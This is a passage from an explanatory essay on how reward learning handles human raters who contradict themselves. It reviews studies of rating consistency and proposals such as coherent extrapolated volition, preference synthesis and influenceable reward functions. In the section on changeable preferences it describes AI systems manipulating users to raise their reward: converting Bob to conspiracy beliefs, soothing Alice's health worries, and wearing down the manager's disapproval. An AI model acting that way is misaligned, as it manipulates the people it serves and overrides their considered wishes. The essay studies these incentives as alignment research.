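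P(A chosen over B) = σ(s(A, B)).

One simple version gives each applicant a position on a circle and sets s for each pair to a multiple of the sine of the angle between them. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart and the multiple is 1.27, then s is 1.10 for each step around the circle, and the model predicts 75% for all three pairs. The assistant then has no best applicant to shortlist, because whichever one it picks, the manager would prefer one of the others three times out of four. It could pick one of the three at random, since no applicant would beat that policy more than half the time.

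### How often people reverse themselves

A perfectly ordinary noisy teacher also contradicts herself. If she picks A over B with probability p, two separate answers from her agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For p = 75%, the chance of giving the same answer twice is 62.5%, so a person with fixed values and only random errors would change her answer on more than a third of repeats. The number of reversals alone therefore can't show a flaw in the standard model, though a pattern in them could, such as a dependence on wording or the time of day.

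*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. This was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

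If nobody switched to calling the answers equal, the formula gives 68% agreement when p = 80%. The 74% corresponds to a p of about 85%, so a model that always chose the answer a person usually favours could predict her strong preferences 85% of the time, which is more often than she agrees with herself. The researchers kept only the strong preferences, and their reward model predicted 73% of them for people it had not trained on. Dropping the "slightly better" ratings removed a lot of noise, but it also removed information about people's mild preferences.

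A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six twice each, with the order of patients and features shuffled to stop people from recognising them. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

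On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6 to 20% of the time. They were steadiest when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and less steady when the advantages were evenly split. Departing 20% of the time means p = 80%, so people are about as consistent on the hard kidney cases as on the chatbot answers. An earlier and smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks.

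Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models' predictions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which would not happen if people had fixed values and their answers varied only through random noise. Some people came to rely on fewer features as the study went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Someone who uses fewer features may have worked out what matters to her, or she may have become bored, and her choices don't show whether an AI should follow her earlier or later answers. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, an AI's prediction error was 5 to 16% higher than for stable people, and it grew over time.

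People seem to judge more consistently when the question leaves less room for interpretation. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and none of their repeated ratings moved by more than one point. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored the sections of 50 research papers twice and ranked them much the same way both times. A language model was even more consistent, but the paper warns that a judge can be consistent because it repeats the same bias. Retesting the manager would likewise not reveal her favouritism towards her old university.

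### Near-repeats in two public datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that anyone modeling a teacher's errors or combining her answers with other people's should first ask whether those answers express preferences at all. Their evidence comes from two datasets that other researchers had collected to study disagreement between people.

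For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at a time for the participant to rate. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider so that people could express how strongly they felt, but acknowledged that it makes each person's ratings noisier.

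In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100 (maximally harmful). They had a language model write 11 versions, ranging from benign to plainly harmful, of each of 5,692 original requests. They then used an algorithm to select 150 that covered a range of topics, with an emphasis on borderline cases.

Neither dataset was designed to retest people, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They used a language model to convert each text to a vector, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.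 One PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The PluriHarms figure overstates how often raters contradict themselves. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, one request is meant to be worse, for example because it asks for a more graphic account of cruelty to an animal, so a careful rater should score the two differently. The detailed results imply that raters scored the worse request more than 15 points higher in 106 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues classify these cases as consistent but also include them in the 240 observations they count as inconsistent. Counting them only as consistent lowers the rate to about 20%.

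The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test, and on these, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. The share was 24% for two requests about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 22% for two about reverse-engineering an app, and 5% for two about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One person gave one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0. However, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The average scores for the reactor requests were 80 and 65, so the raters as a group saw a difference. They may have been reacting to superficial wording, or they may have had a reason to think a request to ignore alarms was worse than one to maximise power output.

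The best evidence in PRISM is 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same message. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed, so we can't use them to estimate how often people score exact repeats differently. The earlier conversation may also have been different, which would matter for a reply to "Do you want to change the topic?" Because PRISM shows two replies from the same model at once, some of the repeats may be identical replies that the person rated side by side. In four of the nine PRISM examples printed in the paper, one of the scores is exactly 50, the middle of the slider. The person may have meant that score as a neutral rating, or may not have moved the slider.

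An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of about 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Those pairs may include different replies to the same message, which people ought to score differently. The median PRISM rater was reportedly inconsistent on 56% of her similar pairs, which is close to the appendix's rate but hard to reconcile with 19.9%.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories, drawing on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions.

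A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. If the manager had to choose between two applicants for a job she knew nothing about, her mark would reveal little about her values. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such answers or give them less weight.

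A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. People choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. A person may also choose one of two bets yet put a higher price on the other. Such answers contain some information about what the person values, but asking another way might have produced different ones, so the remedy is to improve the question and interpret the answers cautiously.

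Some contradictions are measurement artefacts, produced by the rating process. In two PRISM cases, the model merely repeated the person's message. One of these replies received scores of 47 and 1, and the other 91 and 50, which suggests that a rater had not read them or had misunderstood the scale. Such artefacts can be addressed by fixing the task or screening the raters.

A person's genuine preference should stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings of a question, help predict what she does, and fit her views on related questions. It may still waver if she hasn't fully made up her mind.

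To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing answers to different items that involve the same value. For a two-way choice, the first test calculates

T = repeated items with the same answer / all repeated items.

On a 100-point scale, two scores count as the same if they are within, say, 15 points of each other. A T near 0.5 means that the person agrees with herself about as often as two coin tosses match, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a likely sign of non-attitudes. But the manager with two firm moods would also score about 0.5 if her repeats fell at random times of day, and 0.82 if they all fell within the same half of the day. None of the tests would detect two raters who consistently interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive.

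Classifying the 44 PRISM cases took more judgement than these tests suggest. The researchers asked, among other things, what kind of message each case involved and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the reply. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes were all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and seven of the eight factual cases. None of the 18 cases about opinions, values or tasks was classified as a non-attitude.

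Ghafouri and colleagues take this close association with content as support for their categories, but the support is weak because they had used the content to assign the categories. The scores hardly distinguish the categories, since the average difference was 37 points for non-attitudes, 33 for constructed preferences and 31 for artefacts. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, where the paper expects the most serious problems. The other cases may be a poor guide to these, because someone who rates a greeting at random may still have definite views on abortion.

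### Inconsistency that leans one way

The paper's most worrying finding for training is that less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores. For each PluriHarms rater and each harm topic, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of her scores on that topic / expected variance of equally many of her scores picked at random.

A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores for requests on one topic, such as self-harm, vary as much as a random sample of all her scores. The half of the raters with the lower average ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. If unstable judgements tend to be lenient, pooling everyone's ratings lowers the harm scores, and recruiting more raters of the same sort won't correct this.

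Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and labelling it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed 18.6% of these majority labels. The detailed results list 17 reversals, which would be 11% of the 150 requests, so the percentage must refer to a smaller set or include something else. Keeping only the less consistent raters reversed 11 labels. They did not run the simulation with a random half of the raters, which would have shown how many labels change just because the pool of raters changes.

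A more basic problem with the ratio is that it never compares two answers to the same question. Suppose one rater gives five requests about self-harm 90, 90, 95, 90 and 95. Another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95, because some are about keeping a person safe and others are about methods. The first rater averages 92 and will probably count as highly consistent, because her scores barely vary. The second averages 59 and will count as much less consistent, although she may have read the requests more carefully. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests of varying seriousness, so scores within a topic ought to vary. The 13-point difference may partly mean that people who draw distinctions within a topic give lower scores on average. To show that unstable judgements lean towards leniency, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same requests again.

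The effect of a bias also depends on the kind of feedback. A rater who scores everything 13 points lower will change the decisions of a system that blocks requests above a fixed score, but her pairwise choices will stay the same because they depend only on the difference between two options. A bias can distort a reward model that learns from comparisons only if it favours some options over others, as the manager's does.

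Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether they could identify inconsistent raters in advance. Age, education, politics, psychological traits and several other characteristics explained almost none of the variation in consistency. In PluriHarms, differences between topics explained more than four times as much of the variation as differences between raters. Removing the inconsistent raters would therefore leave most of the variation in place.

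### Is it only noise or carelessness?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation for inconsistent feedback, because inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and do well on clear cases, and they depend on wording and content. The kidney study partly supports them. Its participants had also passed attention checks, yet they reversed themselves more often on the harder cases, whereas simple carelessness should affect easy and hard cases alike. But a noisily rational person would also reverse herself more often when she values two options almost equally, so this pattern does not show that participants lacked a preference or constructed one on the spot. For the greetings, carelessness remains a good explanation, because a bored rater has little reason to place the slider precisely.

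Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four kinds of answer need different treatment, and that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that lean one way. They acknowledge that a model can be extended to give each rater her own reliability and each item its own level of noise, which others might consider enough to handle structured errors.

Their first reply seems too strong. Setting the reliability b to zero for an item represents an answer that contains no information about the person's values, so a flexible enough model could learn to ignore non-attitudes if items were repeated often enough to estimate b. Their argument is stronger for systematic variation. A richer model might learn that a rater's scores depend on whether a request mentions alarms, but somebody still has to specify whether that dependence is a mistake or one of her values.

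We also don't know whether sorting the answers improves anything. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving out inconsistent raters, or multiplying each rater's contribution to the training penalty by that rater's reliability score. They have not tested whether either makes a better reward model, and they call this an open question. A filter for consistency could easily make the manager's assistant worse, because it would keep her steady favouritism and discard the close decisions she hesitated over.

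They do show that better evidence need not cost much to gather. Their cheapest scheme repeats 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough only for a rough estimate. Someone who agrees with herself 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats.

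### Shifts during a session

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with one possible cause of structured contradiction, the rater's own condition while she works. Their hypothesis is that people under sustained strain come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and put off giving advice. If a fraction f of the comparisons come from raters in that condition, and it raises the probability of choosing such a reply by δ, then

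observed probability = usual probability + fδ.

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, people choose a reply 53% of the time instead of 50%, and the reward model scores it 0.12 higher than the alternative. Reinforcement learning can magnify this advantage. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of producing that reply over the alternative by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

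These values are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a method for auditing it, but reports no data from raters. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies. They plan a pilot that would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. The pilot could not show that the raters' condition caused any differences.

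Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating replies grows with the amount of distressing material she has seen. Testing this would require records of what each rater saw and when, which companies do not normally release. They also suggest looking for drift within a session in datasets that identify the rater and the time of each judgement. Somebody running their own labelling project could give the same person comparable pairs in both conditions, just as one could give the manager files in the morning and in the evening. Detecting a change from 50% to 65%, the size in their example, would take about 170 comparisons in each condition by the usual statistical standards.

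## Deciding what a person who contradicts herself wants

Suppose repeated tests have confirmed that one of the manager's contradictions is real. In the morning she ranks applicants by their work samples, in the evening she ranks them by their university, and she says she disapproves of the evening ranking. She is away this week, and the assistant has to fill one interview slot. Applicant A sent the better work sample, and applicant B went to the better-known university. In the morning she prefers A by 1 on the reward scale, so with b = 1 she picks A 73% of the time. In the evening she prefers B by 2 and picks B 88% of the time. The assistant could choose between A and B in at least five ways, which don't all lead to the same applicant.

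### Averaging her answers

The standard reward model treats the difference between morning and evening as noise. If the manager does half her marking at each time of day, she picks A in 43% of comparisons. The model then scores B 0.30 higher than A, so the assistant invites B.

That would be right if her morning and evening marks were two noisy readings of one opinion, but she is using two different criteria. The result also depends on when she does her marking, as it did with the inventive and dependable applicants. If she did 70% of it in the morning, the assistant would invite A.

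The timetable is easy to correct for, since a programmer can give the two halves of the day equal weight. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong argues more generally that adding preferences together overcomes most contradictions, because very few human preferences are exactly opposed. In a large pile of files, some applicants will have both a good work sample and a degree from a well-known university, and they rank highest however the assistant weights the two rankings. Averaging is least convincing for a pair like A and B, where the assistant has to go against one of the rankings. It also ignores the manager's statement that she disapproves of one of them.

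### Letting each answer stand in its own setting

The assistant could instead treat the manager's preference as dependent on the time of day. It would then invite A if it drew up the shortlist before noon and B if it drew it up after noon. This reproduces both sets of marks, but it is an absurd way to hire people, and the manager would be unlikely to defend it.

Yet sometimes a person should judge differently in different settings. Suppose she hires programmers in the morning and fundraisers in the evening, and fundraisers need contacts among the graduates of well-known universities. Her marks could be the same as before, but now both rankings make sense, and averaging them would give the wrong ranking for each job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises reward learning for assuming that preferences do not depend on context. To distinguish this case from inconsistency, the assistant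 needs a normative assumption about which features of the setting may change the right answer. Most people would count the job, but not the time of day, as such a feature.

A more careful version of this approach keeps both criteria without trading one off against the other. *Beyond Preferences* suggests representing a person's preferences by several numbers, or by a range, when she has no complete ranking. Suppose A scores 2 for the work sample and 1 for the university, B scores 1 and 3, and C scores 0 and 0. The assistant can reject C, who is worst on both criteria, but it has no basis for ranking A against B. It could shorten a pile of 200 files considerably but still be unable to choose someone for a single slot. A defender would say that the manager has never decided how much the university matters relative to the work sample, and that an assistant with a definite answer would have made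 it up.

### Her words or her marks

If the assistant goes by what the manager said, it gives the university no weight and invites A. If it goes only by her marks, it still has to reconcile the morning marks with the evening ones, most likely by averaging them, and so invites B.

Neither the manager's marks nor what she says about them is reliable on its own. Armstrong observes in the interview that people often invent justifications for what they already wanted to do, especially around others, and that some then adopt these justifications as part of their morality but keep behaving differently. The manager may disapprove of her evening ranking only when a colleague is listening. But an assistant that relies entirely on her marks cannot learn that she regrets some of them.

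Her marks may also reflect knowledge she can't put into words. Perhaps the graduates of one university have worked out well for her, for reasons a work sample doesn't show. Her words can become better evidence if acting on them would require her to give something up. Somebody could offer to hide the applicants' universities from her for the next three months. If she accepts, she has backed her remark with a decision made in advance and with the consequences in mind, whereas a refusal makes the remark look weaker.

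Her answer to the offer would still be behaviour, so interpreting it requires another assumption, that people choose more carefully when they bind themselves beforehand. That seems easier to accept than assuming either that people always mean what they say or that they always do what they think best.

### What she would want if she knew more

Ideal-observer theories settle conflicts between a person's preferences according to what she would choose if she were better informed and more reflective. In *Preferences*, a dissertation on these theories, Vallinder asks how to determine a person's present preferences and how to infer from them what she would prefer with full information.

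The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, because he wanted the diamond. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should serve the volition of humankind as a whole, meaning what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Most of that definition also makes sense for one person.

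If the manager knew more, including how her past hires had turned out, she might find that the university predicts nothing once she has seen a work sample and choose A, or find that it predicts a great deal, choose B and stop disapproving. If she thought for longer, she might notice that her standards change during the day.

The condition "if she were more the person she wishes she were" is harder to apply. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that this is a rationalisation and that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, if the manager's disapproval of her evening ranking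 would survive reflection, the assistant should drop that ranking and invite A.

Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by their distance from the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained the conclusion. At a medium distance, she would need a lot of education and argument first, and at a long distance, she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. The assistant makes a short extrapolation when it concludes that the manager would look at her evening marks and say "ignore those". Predicting that she would replace interviews with a lottery after ten years of study is a much longer extrapolation.

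He thinks that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. He doesn't hold a superintelligence to the same limit, but he wants its reasons for acting to weaken much faster than its reasons for holding back as it extrapolates further from what a person currently wants. Short extrapolations are also the only ones anybody can check by asking her.

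Reflection may not have a single end point, however. Armstrong notes that people can acquire different preferences from the same information, depending on the order in which they receive it. Let w be the share of the manager's decision that depends on the university, with the rest depending on the work sample, and start with w at 0.5. Suppose an argument that work samples predict performance halves w, and an argument that colleagues work better with a shared background moves w halfway towards 1. Then

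work samples first: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

shared background first: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375.

She has heard the same two arguments either way, but the university matters more to her in one case and the work sample in the other. If she kept going over the arguments in turn, w would end up alternating between one third and two thirds forever.

Armstrong also distrusts reflective equilibrium as a stopping point, where a person's preferences no longer conflict with her preferences about what to prefer. Someone could reach it by coming to want nothing at all, or one very simple thing. He thinks losing things people value is a greater danger than leaving their preferences untidy, and he wants a result that stays close to the person's original preferences.

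Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. He calls unpredictability in an extrapolation "spread", and says that an AI facing too much of it should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes using the different end points by superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and looking for what has the most coherent support among them. In the manager's case, the assistant could simulate her reflecting in many different orders and act only where the simulated managers agree. They might all reject C, but they would disagree about A and B.

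This is a sensible precaution, but it means extrapolation helps least with the contradictions that are hardest to resolve. Somebody also has to decide which arguments the simulated manager hears, since she might fall for a bad one. Yudkowsky does not specify the extrapolation procedure. He calls it "something complicated" and points out that labelling a process an extrapolation of someone's volition doesn't make it one.

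### Building one ranking from her preferences about her preferences

The manager's disapproval is a meta-preference, a preference about which of her own preferences should count. Armstrong's research agenda gives meta-preferences a definite role in combining everything a person wants into one utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. It starts from the view that what she says and what she does are both evidence about her preferences, and that the preferences themselves lie in the mental models she uses to judge outcomes as better or worse. The procedure has six steps:

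1. **Find her partial preferences.** A partial preference is a judgement that one situation is better than another when very little differs between them, such as "other things being equal, I'd rather interview the person with the better work sample". The AI brings these out with short hypothetical questions, because long ones might create preferences she didn't have.
2. **Measure the weight of each one**, meaning how strongly she holds it.
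3. **Group similar preferences and extend them** to situations she has never considered.
4. **Add them together.** Preferences about the world go into a weighted sum. Preferences about herself, such as wanting to be a fair person, are more fragile, so by default the procedure combines them in a way that doesn't sacrifice any one of them completely.
5. **Apply her meta-preferences**, which raise or lower the weights of the preferences beneath them.
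6. **Apply any preferences she has about the procedure itself.** For example, she might want it to give less weight to questions that she answers differently each time.

Armstrong wants a utility function because it is stable. Someone without one might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, then stop when she noticed that the next swap would take her back to the mousse. The dessert she ended up with would depend on the order of the offers.

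For A and B, the work sample has a weight of 1 and the university has a weight of 2, so B leads by 1 before the fifth step. If the manager's disapproval has a weight of 0.6, it reduces the university's weight to 1.4, and B still leads by 0.4. If it has a weight of 1.5, the university's weight falls to 0.5, and A leads by 0.5. The strength of her disapproval therefore determines who gets the interview. *Toy model #6* similarly says that a person's rational preferences dominate the others only if she puts great weight on her own rationality.

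*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has one meta-preference for treating eggs and cubes symmetrically, and another for counting only preferences that involve the bins. The meta-preference about bins eliminates the robot's preferences about where objects sit on a conveyor belt, because those preferences have small weights. The meta-preference for symmetry is too weak to stop the robot from caring slightly more about one kind of object than the other.

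In the example, the procedure also gave eggs a positive value at some places on the belt, which makes no sense. The robot had never compared an egg on the belt with an egg anywhere else, so the procedure used a default. The meta-preference about the bins happened to remove this error, but a person would have far more missing comparisons, and there is no reason to expect a suitable meta-preference for each.

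Meta-preferences can also contradict each other. Armstrong treats this like any other conflict and combines them by weight. Suppose the manager disapproves of ranking by university, with a weight of 1.5, but also believes that she shouldn't second-guess her instincts about people, with a weight of 1.2. The university's weight goes down by 1.5 and up by 1.2, ending at 1.7, and B is ahead again. Each meta-preference may refer only to those below it, so the procedure cannot loop and always reaches a result.

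The procedure is guaranteed to give a result because its designers wrote default rules, which decide when the manager's own views are evenly balanced. Armstrong accepts this. He aims for an adequate synthesis rather than an ideal one, writes down the choices so that others can see them, and would consider the approach a failure if a small change to the procedure could lead to disaster. This standard is reasonable for an AI that might reshape the world, but it does little for A and B. Picking the wrong one of two decent applicants isn't a disaster, so the procedure could meet the standard while deciding between them arbitrarily.

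Nobody can yet carry out the first two steps for a real person. Armstrong expects these steps to draw on neuroscience, and he considers finding the partial preferences the most important part of the project. A reader of the toy model pointed out that answers to questions are hard to rely on, because people are bad at using a consistent scale for things that differ hugely in value and may not know it.

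Armstrong also left unresolved how to handle a preference against being told by a machine what one really wants, which may lead the manager to reject an answer simply because a machine produced it. He suggested involving people in constructing their own utility functions. He also raised the possibility that an AI with a safe enough synthesis of a person's preferences might subtly move her preferences towards that synthesis.

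### Preferences that the AI can change

An AI might change what people want even if nobody designed it to. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, leaving her truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

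Their model gives the person a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. When the AI takes action a in situation s, both the situation and the person can change:

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a).

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward under θ's reward function. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Someone then has to decide which θ's reward function to use when evaluating each action.

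They illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one the AI shows him at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and as a believer he rates each later one at +100. Doing nothing scores zero. Over three steps, an AI that keeps showing him conspiracy theories collects −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone.

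Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives the AI could have:

| Objective | Whose reward function counts | What happens to Bob | What it permits or forbids more generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | Permits influence whenever later satisfaction outweighs the early cost |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything | The AI converts him even if it plans one step ahead | Permits any influence that the person endorses afterwards |
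| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI leaves him alone, but if he starts as a believer it keeps him one | Can forbid a change of mind that the person would later value |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond where they would have gone anyway |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | The AI leaves him alone | Forbids all influence, including good teaching |
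| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | The AI leaves him alone | Permits clickbait and forbids planning ahead |
| Privileged | One version that the designers select | Depends on the version | Permits whatever that version wants |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | The AI leaves him alone | Forbids anything that any version considers worse than having no AI |

An AI that ignores changes in a person's preferences can still cause them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he became one. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and rates his life at −10 at every step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the original Derek wanted it to. The same can happen under the privileged objective, a category in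 which Carroll and colleagues include both Yudkowsky's proposal and attempts to correct for cognitive biases.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious of the eight. Write EU(π, θ) for the total reward that the version of the person in state θ would expect from policy π. The AI may use only policies that satisfy

EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing, θ) for every θ.

Among these, it must pick a policy that cannot be made better for one version of the person without being made worse for another. It may influence the person if every version approves. In many situations, including Bob's, only doing nothing qualifies.

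The assistant has a similar opportunity to change the manager's mind. Suppose she rates its shortlists at 3 a week when it ranks by work sample. If she stopped disapproving of the university ranking, she would rate shortlists ranked that way at 5 a week. To persuade her, the assistant would have to spend one week telling her that every good firm hires this way, which would annoy her and earn −2. Over H weeks, persuading her yields a total of 5(H − 1) − 2, and respecting her disapproval yields 3H. Respecting her disapproval gives the higher total over three weeks (9 against 8), but persuasion does over four (13 against 12).

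Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead. Shortening its horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait brings reward immediately but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

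We can also apply ParetoUD to A and B by treating the morning manager and the evening manager as two versions of one person. If she would have interviewed C without the assistant's help, the assistant may invite either A or B, because both versions prefer either of them to C. If she would have interviewed B, the rule forbids inviting A, because the evening version prefers B. What the rule permits therefore depends on whom she would have interviewed without help, and doesn't take into account her disapproval of the evening ranking.

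Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because it has no explicit place for meta-preferences. Its reward functions can evaluate what the AI does, but they cannot directly evaluate a change from one reward function to another. The model also assumes that the AI knows all the reward functions and how they change, and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. With real people, the AI would have to learn the reward functions and how they change, and "doing nothing" is hard to define for a system already in daily use.

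Another limitation is that, even with perfect knowledge, the model can be used to work out which influence each objective rewards but not which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure also fits stories in which the AI's influence seems desirable. Suppose the AI offers Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be identical, but leaving him alone no longer looks obviously right.

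### Norms for the assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Micah Carroll also co-wrote, argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong target for AI. According to the paper, people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Decision theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. When a person's preferences change or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what being aligned with her means. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, likewise questions whether a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values.

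*Beyond Preferences* proposes reserving reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to measure their values on a common scale. In other cases, it proposes that an AI should follow normative standards suited to its role. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and a specialised system should meet the standards of its task. Stakeholders would negotiate and agree on these standards.

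For a shortlisting assistant, the firm, its managers and representatives of the applicants might agree on three rules. The assistant should judge applicants on evidence relevant to the job, treat the same file the same way at any time of day, and never try to change a manager's mind except by giving her accurate information. If the university isn't relevant to this job, the assistant invites applicant A. It doesn't have to find out what the manager really wants, and it won't spend a week wearing down her disapproval, even if she might be pleased afterwards.

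These rules settle the present case but leave many others open. Suppose two applicants have equally good and equally relevant work samples, but one is inventive and the other is dependable. A good assistant would follow the manager's wishes here. If she prefers one applicant in the morning and the other in the evening, somebody again has to choose whether to average her preferences, ask what she would want on reflection, or use one of the other methods.

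The standards also have to come from people. Those who negotiate them may be biased, may say one thing in a meeting and another about a particular file, and will disagree about, for example, whether a degree is relevant evidence for a research post. An AI that learned the standards from their judgements would have the same difficulty separating their principles from their mistakes as it had with the manager.

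So the proposal only moves much of the problem, though arguably to a better place. People would openly decide which of the manager's preferences the assistant may act on before it learned anything from her marks. In ordinary training, which preferences it acts on depends on the loss function and the proportion of her marking that she does in the evening, without anyone discussing it.

A standard written for managers in general will sometimes overrule a manager who has a good reason to depart from it. She may know, for example, that one university teaches a technique that the job requires but that work samples don't show. A well-designed standard would let her explain this, but somebody would then have to judge whether her explanation was a good reason or an excuse.

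## How optimisation exploits a teacher's blind spots

However the assistant settles what the manager wants, it ends up giving each applicant a score, and the score is partly wrong:

score = true value + error.

The assistant shortlists the applicants with the highest scores. An applicant can score highly by being good or by being overrated, so this selects for both. If the assistant shortlisted people at random, the errors in their scores would mostly cancel out.

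Suppose value and error are independent, and each has a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum, the score, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top applicant out of 100 scores about 3.5. On average, half of that (about 1.8) is value and the other half is error. An assistant that could see the true values would have picked an applicant with a value of about 2.5.

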